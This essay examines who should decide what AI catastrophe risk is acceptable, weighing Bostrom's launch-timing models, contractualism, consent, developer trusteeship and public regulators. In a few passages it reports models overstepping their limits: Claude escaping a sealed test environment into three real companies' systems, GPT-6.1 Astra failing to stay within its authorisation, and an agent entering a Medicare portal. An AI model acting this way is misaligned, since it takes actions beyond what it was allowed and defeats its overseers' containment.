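If the choice is between launching now and never launching, almost everyone should accept almost any risk, because 1,400 years are at stake. But the best time to launch still depends on how long a person has left to live. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. By the formula above, someone with 8 years left should prefer to launch at once, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is down to 13 per cent. In the same model, the person with 8 years left has only about a one in five chance of surviving that wait.

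Bostrom recognises this conflict. He says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore bring the date forward. He rejects the objection that the young have a stronger claim because a person of seventy has already had a full life. He argues that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He may be right, but the dispute is about how to weigh one person's claims against another's, and no calculation of individual benefit can settle that.

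### What the surgery comparison leaves out

A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, critics objected that his comparison to heart surgery gives the choice to a social planner and ignores the patient's preferences. They said that people want more than long and pleasant lives, and that some want their children to grow up or want to live in a world they understand.

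Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does make the final decision, but that working out the trade-offs for him is still useful. Similarly, he said, one can study how the timing of AI would affect different interests without settling who ought to decide. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it means that the calculation is only useful as advice to whoever already has the right to decide.

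In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström is harsher. He admires Bostrom's earlier work but finds it elitist that the new paper does not mention consent. He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of being killed by AI they would accept for a thousand-year life, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95, 20 or even 1 per cent. He considers it paternalism to say that such people misunderstand their own interests, and although he does not oppose all paternalism, he rejects a version that gambles with everyone's life. He agrees that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

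He offers no survey to support his guess about public opinion, but he identifies a real gap in the argument. The models assign a value to years of life, and a person who values other things more might not agree to a course of action based on them.

Another objection is that the go/no-go rule does not distinguish between two very different events. In the first, there is a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies, and otherwise everybody lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, certainly die, and the rest live for 1,400 years. Each person can expect 42 years in both cases, slightly more than the 40 she has now, so the rule permits both. Bostrom himself allows *p* to stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A critic in the discussion argued that most people would find the second event horrifying, and that the first is even worse for anyone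 who cares at all about later generations.

Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only what would raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. Yet he labels his lists of limits "Acceptable AI-risk", and in his abstract he describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting". He also suggested that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that a lottery with equal chances would still have very unequal results. Both points are plausible, but anyone who relies on them has accepted that improving each person's prospects is not always enough, because how people die and how evenly the harm falls also matter.

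### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism, a moral theory developed chiefly by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers a more principled defence of the view. It holds that an act is right only if the agent could justify it to every individual. Each person may object only on her own behalf. The agent should compare the strongest objection to each option and choose the option where that objection is weakest. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A contractualist would save Ann however many people would get the headache, because the theory does not add their smaller complaints together.

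Contractualists disagree about what a person may object to when an act is risky. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the *ex ante* view, that a person's complaint depends on her prospects before anyone acts. Rüger explains the argument through Frick's example of a million children who will die of a virus unless vaccinated. Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, independently of the others.

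Suppose that a healthy life scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. If Ann were the only child, Vaccine 1 would give her an expected score of 8 and Vaccine 2 a score of 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would pick Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, the decision-maker can tell each family that the choice was in their child's best interest. Frick would not allow a third vaccine that saves 999,000 children but is certain to fail a thousand whose names are known, because those thousand could never have expected to benefit.

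The *ex post* answer depends on who ends up harmed. Vaccine 2 will kill about a thousand children, and the chance that it kills none is practically zero. A dead child has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so contractualists who judge by outcomes choose Vaccine 1. Scanlon once took this position but, as Rüger notes, later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's paper.

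Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but rejects it because of cases like this one. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. If he shoots at the one weak box, the person inside dies. If he shoots at the other 25, the heavy glass stops the bullets but shatters and disfigures the people inside, who drop from 10 to 9.5 on the same scale. Somebody must choose where he shoots. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that she should live. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage then has an expected score of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. If the choice is judged by each hostage's prospects, the person in the weak box should now die, and Rüger cannot see why covering the glass should make that difference.

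The case matters for AI because developers rarely know who will be harmed. If criminals used a widely available model to attack hospitals, some patient might be almost certain to die, but no one could say which. A developer could justify the release to every patient by her prospects if each stood to gain more from the model than she risked, but if outcomes are what count, it would have to justify the release to the patient who dies. The *ex post* argument applies less directly to a risk that would kill either everyone or no one, which is less like the vaccine because there may well be no victims.

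Some contractualists look for a position between the two. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk rather than the risk the decision-maker perceives. If this is right, developers cannot rely on their own estimates to weaken a complaint. A finished model may already have a flaw that makes disaster likely, in which case a developer's estimate of a 10 per cent risk mostly reflects how little the developer knows.

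It is also hard to see why the victim of an accident should be compensated if a good prospect beforehand is all that anyone can demand. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that *ex ante* contractualism fails to explain why the victims of useful but risky practices deserve reasonable compensation. This is a serious weakness, because most people think a driver who injures a pedestrian owes them something, even if both could expect to benefit from allowing cars.

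In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) nevertheless draws a fairly cautious rule from *ex ante* reasoning. He argues that regulators should permit a socially beneficial but risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. They could make an activity meet this standard by requiring strict safety measures or by directing some of the benefits to people who would otherwise lose. Under this rule, an AI company could not justify a risk to a bystander by pointing to what its users gain.

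### When hypothetical consent carries weight

Defenders of the view often say that every rational person would consent. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) discusses two objections to this reasoning. The first is that hypothetical consent lacks the authority of actual consent. The second is that it adds nothing to the reasons a person would have for consenting. If an unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live, then her wish to live already justifies the transfusion.

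Enoch thinks both objections go too far. He asks the reader to imagine a second unconscious patient who would benefit just as much from the transfusion but has a deep religious commitment to refusing blood. He is not sure whether her commitment makes it wrong to treat her, but he is confident that it makes some moral difference. Since the benefit is the same for both patients, the difference seems to lie in what each would have agreed to.

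Enoch also answers the charge that hypothetical consent adds nothing. The first patient might have agreed because she feared death, loved her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor need not know which, so long as she would have agreed. But Enoch suspects that this reply works less well for claims about what people would accept if they were rational, because asking what a rational person would agree to may just be asking what there is good reason to do. The argument from expected benefit has this problem. It says that people would agree because the launch is good for them, so their imagined agreement adds nothing to the case for launching beyond the benefit itself.

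Hypothetical consent adds something beyond expected benefit only if it reflects what people actually care about, so the decision-maker has to find out what that is. Some people would give almost anything for another century of life, while others have religious or personal reasons to reject it. Those who would reject it are like the patient who refuses a blood transfusion, and a longer life expectancy does not show that they would agree to the risk.

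Enoch distinguishes two things that people want from autonomy: nonalienation, which is having what happens to them fit their deepest commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the authority to decide for themselves. He argues that hypothetical consent can help with nonalienation but never with sovereignty. If a developer correctly predicted that everyone would welcome superintelligence and went ahead, it would not be acting against their values, but it would still have made a decision that was theirs to make. Unlike the doctor of an unconscious patient, the developer could at least have asked them or their representatives.

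### The cost of delay

Asking the people exposed to the risk takes time, and people die in the meantime. If superintelligence could have saved them, a one-year pause would lead to up to 62 million deaths, at Bostrom's rate of 170,000 a day. Anyone who demands a pause is therefore also choosing for others, some of whom would rather take the risk now. Critics of AI companies sometimes write as if a pause would harm no one, and Bostrom is right to correct them.

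A delay would probably do less harm than that, at least at first, because even a successful launch would not save everyone who would otherwise die in the following year. Bostrom himself points out, when discussing AI short of superintelligence, that new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world. Advances in ordinary medicine would also reduce the harm of waiting. He calculates that if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years would do less harm than waiting 10 years does now.

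A pause can also do harm. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways one could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computing power might build up during the pause and make later progress more sudden, or a temporary halt might become a permanent ban.

These are good reasons to consider the harm done by waiting, but they don't establish who should weigh it against the risks. In the surgical case, a patient who will die without an operation still has the right to refuse it, and the urgency does not give the surgeon the right to decide. Delay mostly harms the old and the sick, while an early launch puts more of a young person's life at risk, so the argument from delay adds another group with a strong claim to be heard.

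Bostrom expects that the length of any final pause may depend on a deliberate choice by company leaders or policymakers. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to slow down by itself and use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends once a competitor catches up. But he also notes that the people who take part in a successful launch might gain an outsized share of the profit and glory. The leader of such a company would have a large personal stake in deciding how long everyone else should wait and how much risk they should bear.

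## The view that developers may decide as trustees

Some people would leave the decision to the companies that build frontier models, provided those companies act as trustees for the people they expose to risk. Supporters of this view accept that the head of an AI company has a large personal stake in the outcome, and they rely on duties and oversight to keep that stake from determining the decision.

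### The developers' case

A developer knows its own model better than anyone else. Its staff chose the training data, ran the tests and can read the logs of what the model did, while outside evaluators have usually seen only what the company showed them. A developer can also act at once. It can stop a training run without a new law, and a law written for today's models may be out of date before it takes effect.

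A developer's choices also affect how large the risk is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards, and that the danger of losing control depends on how carefully it trains a model and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. But the weaker claim, that careful developers impose less risk than careless ones, is hard to dispute, and it gives people some reason to want careful developers to lead the field.

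Amodei also believes that a careful company can lead others to improve, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies take much more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but it is one executive's account of his own firm, and he gives no figures. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

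### Whether rivals excuse the risk

Developers also say that if they held back, less careful rivals would take the lead. This argument has already changed company policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". In 2023, Anthropic wrote that its scaling policy implicitly required it to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its ability to comply, in a passage that readers of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* discussed at the time.

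Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit alone to the industry-wide measures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

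The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), retains two promises to delay, both for models that could automate AI research or sharply accelerate it. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the argument from rivals describes. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

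Under this policy, Anthropic could publish a finding that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and continue its work anyway. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, treats the ability to send that signal as a useful feature. The public would at least learn of the danger, but bystanders who read the finding would also learn that the company intended to keep contributing to a risk to them that it considered too high.

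Philosophers have long asked whether one person's wrongdoing can make another's permissible. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A weapons laboratory offers him a job. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and push the research faster. Williams used the case to attack the idea that only the total result matters, arguing that this idea leaves out George's special responsibility for what he himself does.

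Suppose George takes the job and one of his weapons kills someone. He has a serious answer to the victim's family if the victim would have been in more danger without him, but the fact that another man would have done the same does not excuse him. The argument from rivals can therefore justify the company's taking part at most as a lesser evil, and only if it leaves the people exposed safer than they would otherwise have been.

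Being safer than one's rivals is not enough to meet that condition. Let *a* be the chance that the company itself causes a catastrophe, *b* the chance that its rivals cause one if it stays out, and *b*′ the chance that they cause one if it takes part. If the risks are independent, taking part lowers the total only when

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*′) < *b*, which means *b*′ < (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

The table is based on the assumptions that rivals would pose a 10 per cent risk without the company, and that the company, being more careful, would add 3 per cent of its own.

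| Rivals' risk once the company takes part | Total risk | Effect of taking part |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, because competition makes them hurry | 14.6% | Worse by 4.6 points |
| 10%, unchanged | 12.7% | Worse by 2.7 points |
| 7.2% | 10% | None |
| 6%, because they copy its safeguards | 8.8% | Better by 1.2 points |

The company's presence does good only if it cuts its rivals' risk by more than a quarter, even though it is more than three times as safe as they are together. Amodei claims in his Race to the Top argument that Anthropic does lower its rivals' risk, but he concedes that leading also accelerates the field, which has the opposite effect. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

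Every developer can also make the same argument. Suppose five companies each create a 3 per cent risk. Each can point out that its own departure would only reduce the total risk from 14.1 to 11.5 per cent, because the other four would remain. If all five reason this way, nobody leaves, and each remains one of the rivals that the others cite as an excuse for staying.

A person who defends an action as necessary should normally have tried the alternatives first. Lifland (2026) makes this argument for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without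 losing. Amodei had already argued that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build the technology first and because its benefits are great.

There is some evidence that rivals would cooperate. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that when Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported him. Donald Trump refused, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Companies can state their support without acting on it, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government help. Still, a company whose main American competitors have said they would like to slow down can no longer simply assume that they would keep going if it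 slowed down.

### The conditions medicine and trust law impose

The company has to judge whether the argument holds in a given month, and it profits if it concludes that the argument does. Medicine and trust law have long dealt with people who decide for others while having a financial interest in the decision.

In *Deciding for Others*, a standard work on medical proxies, Buchanan and Brock (1989) separate how a proxy should choose from who the proxy should be and when somebody else should intervene. A proxy should first follow any instructions the patient left. If there are none, he should use substituted judgement, choosing what she would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about her for that, he should follow the best-interests standard and choose what is best for her. Buchanan and Brock presume that the family should decide, because relatives tend to know the patient and care about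 her, but relatives can lose that authority through neglect or a serious conflict of interest.

These rules are for patients who cannot decide for themselves, whereas most people exposed to frontier AI can. Trust law is a closer model because it also covers competent adults. A capable member of a pension scheme may leave the investments to trustees who understand bonds better than she does. The trustees owe her loyalty and reasonable care and must keep accounts, and a court can review their conduct and remove them. In English law, beneficiaries who are all competent adults and together own the whole interest can end the trust against the trustees' wishes.

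A legitimate proxy must be appointed by someone entitled to do so, be loyal to the people represented, be competent, and choose by a known standard. Someone independent must also be able to review the proxy's decisions and remove one who does badly.

The learned-intermediary doctrine in American product law looks even more like the arrangement developers want. Under this doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who weighs the danger for the patient. But the doctor does not work for the manufacturer, knows the individual patient, and still needs the patient's consent. American courts have also made exceptions for some mass vaccination programmes, in which no doctor weighs each person's case, and have required the manufacturer to ensure that warnings reach the people vaccinated. A company that releases a frontier model is in the manufacturer's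 position, but nobody in the doctor's role weighs the risks for bystanders.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have written down who may approve a risky model. OpenAI's rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
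| Who can block | The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision | The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release |
| Stated standard | Whether benefits to the world justify the risks | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks at set capability thresholds |

Nobody exposed to the risks appointed the people in this table. In a *60 Minutes* interview that CBS broadcast on 16 November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," and added that this was one reason he had always argued for regulation. The answer does him credit, but he also conceded that he does not meet the condition of appointment, on which the other conditions of trusteeship depend.

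A medical proxy or a trustee would use a different standard from Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Anthropic undertakes to explain whether its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. A model could pass this test of total benefit while leaving some people worse off, whereas a proxy owes a duty to the person represented, and a trustee with several beneficiaries has to be fair between them. OpenAI's framework sets capability thresholds, which are model abilities that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks, and at "Critical" the rule also applies during development. This protects each person somewhat better because large benefits elsewhere cannot excuse a large danger, but the company's leadership judges what is sufficient.

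Loyalty is hard to secure in a company that has to raise money and sell its product. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the new agreements require the company to consider only its mission when it makes safety and security decisions. If OpenAI's directors obey that rule, it comes close to a trustee's duty. Anthropic forbids its external reviewers to have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there, but it sets no such condition for the two officers who make the decision. In September, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

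Trust law is strict about such conflicts even when the beneficiary loses nothing. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case of 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took it for himself. Anyone else could have taken the lease, but the court made the trustee give the child the benefit. It reasoned that trustees who could profit whenever a renewal failed would not try hard to obtain one. Similarly, a developer that is allowed to proceed whenever coordination with its rivals fails has less reason to make coordination succeed.

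Anthropic has at least recognised this danger. Its two officers normally approve a Risk Report, the company's published assessment of its models, and inform the Board and the Trust afterwards. Anthropic gave the Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, the power to elect an eventual majority of the Board. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals pose similar dangers anyway, both bodies must approve the report. The Trust can therefore block a decision based on that claim, which is where a disinterested judge is most needed. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, so one of the two officers seeking approval would presumably decide whether they need it.

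The Trust can also demand an external review and must approve the choice of reviewers, but it can only advise when the Board changes the policy. Those exposed to the risk have no role, so Anthropic was able to replace its pledge in February without asking any of the people the pledge was meant to protect.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has broader formal powers. It belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* gave the committee, together with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified during Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it has delayed releases. The coalition calls this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to do its job, which seems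 right, since outsiders know little about what the committee asked for or how long the delays lasted.

The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who worked at the American government's centre for AI standards, to the committee. His expertise should help it question the company's staff. But a power to halt releases would not have helped Australia in June, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that entered the Medicare portal. The committee's remit covers safety practices throughout OpenAI, so it could also examine such experiments if it hears about them in time.

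### How the companies behaved in 2026

Both companies gave up something for safety in 2026. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, one of its most capable models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it stopped further work with tool use on its most capable models. Late that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

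These decisions presumably reduced both companies' revenue or delayed their work, so they are better evidence of good faith than any policy document. They also weaken the argument from rivals. OpenAI evidently thought it could stop for a while despite the competition, so the race allows at least some caution.

The case against the companies is more about their competence than their motives. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* describes a cybersecurity test in which Claude escaped a supposedly sealed environment and got into the systems of three real companies. Britain's AI Security Institute has documented other unauthorised online actions by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Digital Trends also cites a *Washington Post* report that militants in northern Yemen used Claude's coding tools while developing guidance software for rockets. Claude blocked many but not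 all of their requests, and the militants did not succeed in building the weapons.

An accident does not prove that a trustee has failed in his duty, since the law requires reasonable care, not perfect results. One escape from a test might be bad luck. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that incidents like the one at Hugging Face, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at his own company. When several expert firms fail to contain their tests, the claim that developers know their models best is much less reassuring, because even if it is true, their knowledge may not be enough.

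OpenAI's pauses followed incidents it had failed to prevent. Withholding a model before it causes trouble shows more foresight, so the decisions to withhold Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra count for more in the developers' favour. In every case, though, the company itself decides when to hold back and when to resume.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay was partly a response to that record. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He wrote that current models are a "gold mine" of such lessons, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an agreement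 with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic began to do so within about a month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said that a team from METR had started to receive access like that of Anthropic's own employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's internal risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without prior approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data and details of how the models work. These terms are a marked improvement on those for METR's earlier report on an OpenAI model, when OpenAI's staff had to approve the text.

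METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and may publish without permission. METR, on the highest tier, may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Altman has promised that OpenAI will admit evaluators too. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing that legislation require embedded evaluators.

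Embedded evaluators meet much of the condition of independent review. They may also be the closest AI has to a learned intermediary, since they receive information that the public cannot see or could not use, and report what it means. But a patient can usually choose her doctor and refuse the drug, whereas the public did not choose METR and METR cannot refuse a release. Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. Ignoring a damning report from METR would embarrass Anthropic, which is a real constraint on a company that sells itself on safety, but METR could not stop Anthropic from doing so.

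### Why good use of power may not be enough

Some philosophers would object to a developer's position even if its directors were loyal, its staff careful and its decisions sensible. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, begin with residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 slashed the tyres of self-driving cars on trial in their streets and threw rocks at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father said that he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his mother complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part. Although the trial did the family no physical harm, Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the company wronged them by having power over their safety that they could not check.

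They take this idea from republican political theory, chiefly from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Republican theorists often discuss an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The master may be very unlikely to interfere, but he could change his mind tomorrow and nobody would stop him. These theorists consider the man unfree because he depends on the master's goodwill. Pettit calls such power domination. It is arbitrary because its holder can use it at will and with impunity, and the people subject to it have no control over how he uses it.

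Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk on someone involves domination when the person imposing it has power over her, she depends on that person for her safety, and she cannot control how that person uses the power. Each condition is a matter of degree. A swimming coach exposes a pupil to danger, but the pupil can easily find another coach. A Medicare patient could not get out of reach of OpenAI's agent, could not have stopped the run, and has no comparable power over OpenAI.

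If they are right, the companies' restraint in 2026 does not answer the objection, because a kind master also shows restraint. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He may well mean it, but the promise takes effect only if Anthropic's own beliefs change, and the people exposed to the risks cannot invoke it.

The argument seems to condemn far too much, since someone who throws a frisbee in a park also endangers strangers at his own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is always a reason against imposing a risk, but that other considerations, such as the benefits of letting people drive or play, often outweigh it. They deny that possible future benefits outweigh it in the case of the self-driving cars. A developer could accept this reply and insist that the benefits of frontier AI are much larger than those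 of self-driving cars. Maheshwari and Nyholm give no method for making that comparison, so their account does not show that every developer acts wrongly.

Developers can also say that they do not act with impunity. They face courts, customers and some safety laws, and an Australian parliamentary inquiry questioned an OpenAI executive in public. These checks reduce the domination, although in the Medicare case they worked only afterwards. One company's withdrawal would not remove the domination, since the bystander would still depend on the goodwill of the remaining companies. The objection therefore supports taking the final decision away from all developers but gives little reason to ask just one to stop.

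Maheshwari and Nyholm would add to Hansson's rule of fair exchange the condition that the system of risk-taking must not involve domination. Money alone does not satisfy this condition, because a person can be compensated and remain just as much at the company's mercy. She also needs protections that let her resist, and some part in the decision, with a real chance to contest it and hold the company to account. Maheshwari and Nyholm do not specify a procedure for this. For a frontier developer, it would have to give someone who answers to the people exposed to the risk the power to block a dangerous run before it begins.

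## The view that public authorities should decide

An airline needs a public authority's approval before it can fly a new type of aircraft, and so does a power company before it can start a reactor. The authority can refuse even if the company's own engineers are satisfied. Some people want the same arrangement for frontier AI. They want an authority to set the acceptable level of risk, check that developers keep within it, and stop those who do not.

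In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, companies must show that their products meet the standard, and inspectors return to check that they still do. AI, by contrast, relies mainly on companies governing themselves. This may only be because AI is newer, since other industries also got their rules late, often after a disaster. For example, the United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed.

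### The regulator's claim to legitimacy

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls regulators "the most legitimate actors" to decide how much risk is too much. Its main argument is about incentives. A developer keeps much of the profit from a release while other people bear much of the possible harm, so it has a reason to set its risk limit too high. A regulator has no product to sell and is supposed to also consider the harm to others.

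This explains why developers are badly placed to choose, but not why public authorities should choose instead. A well-meaning charity has no product to sell either, and nobody would let it license nuclear reactors. A stronger case for public authorities rests on how they get their power and what they must do when they use it.

A regulator acts under a law that an elected legislature passed and can repeal. MacLean's work on consent suggests that voting for that legislature is poor evidence that anyone agreed to a particular risk. But voting does give lawmakers an appointment from the public, which Amodei admitted he and Altman lack. Most of the adults exposed to the risk can choose who makes the rules and later choose someone else.

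Regulators in most democracies must also give their reasons in public. They publish a draft rule with the evidence for it, invite comments and explain the final version. A nurse with no time to read this still benefits, because scientists, journalists and rival experts can read it and object on her behalf. If the regulator ignores them, they can often appeal to a court, which may overturn a decision that breaks the law or disregards the evidence. This partly answers Maheshwari and Nyholm's complaint about domination, because a regulator whose decisions a court can reverse cannot use its power however it likes.

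A regulator can apply one limit to every company. Developers that comply then lose no ground to domestic rivals, so they have much less excuse to say that if they held back, a careless competitor would take the lead. A regulator can also limit the total risk, which no developer can do alone. If five companies each create an independent 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total is about 1 per cent. With ten companies, each would have to halve its risk to keep the total the same, and only someone with authority over all ten could make them do it.

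Governments do not always meet these conditions. In August 2026 the White House met the leading developers to end confusion over the regulation of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the resulting rules would not be public and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. A government that hides its rules gives up much of its advantage over a company, because outsiders cannot examine its reasons or tell whether it treats every firm alike.

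### How a risk threshold works

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, an AI system may add no more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. Whoever sets the limit also has to say which harms count, over what period and in what area. If a company estimates that the risk is above the limit, it adds safeguards and estimates again.

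The best-known example comes from aviation, where guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely at no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Aviation regulators explain this figure using the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs were to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each one a hundredth of the total.

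The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals relative to the risks people already face. Under these goals, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of dying of cancer. If one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first goal limits a nearby resident's risk of dying in a reactor accident to one in two million a year.

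Engineers cannot easily work with a goal of that kind, so the commission also uses figures for the plant itself. Behrens and Özcan give these as, per reactor-year, less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage and less than a one in a million chance of a large release of radiation. A country with a hundred reactors exactly at the first limit could expect core damage about once a century. Behrens and Özcan say operators must show that they meet these levels. However, Koessler and colleagues quote the commission as using its safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements, which gives the numbers a less direct role in any one decision.

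Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Many industries set separate limits for workers and the public.

Experts cannot derive any of these numbers from engineering alone. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. Some of that spread reflects differences between the activities, since the survey compared British rules for transporting dangerous substances with Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations. But a 100,000-fold gap also reflects different views about how much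 safety is worth paying for. These differing views support the case for a public decision, for the reason Asveld gives. However, regulators often choose without much reasoning of their own. Most of those that Koessler and colleagues looked at appear to have copied a figure from another industry or country, and few had systematically compared costs and benefits.

### How capability thresholds differ

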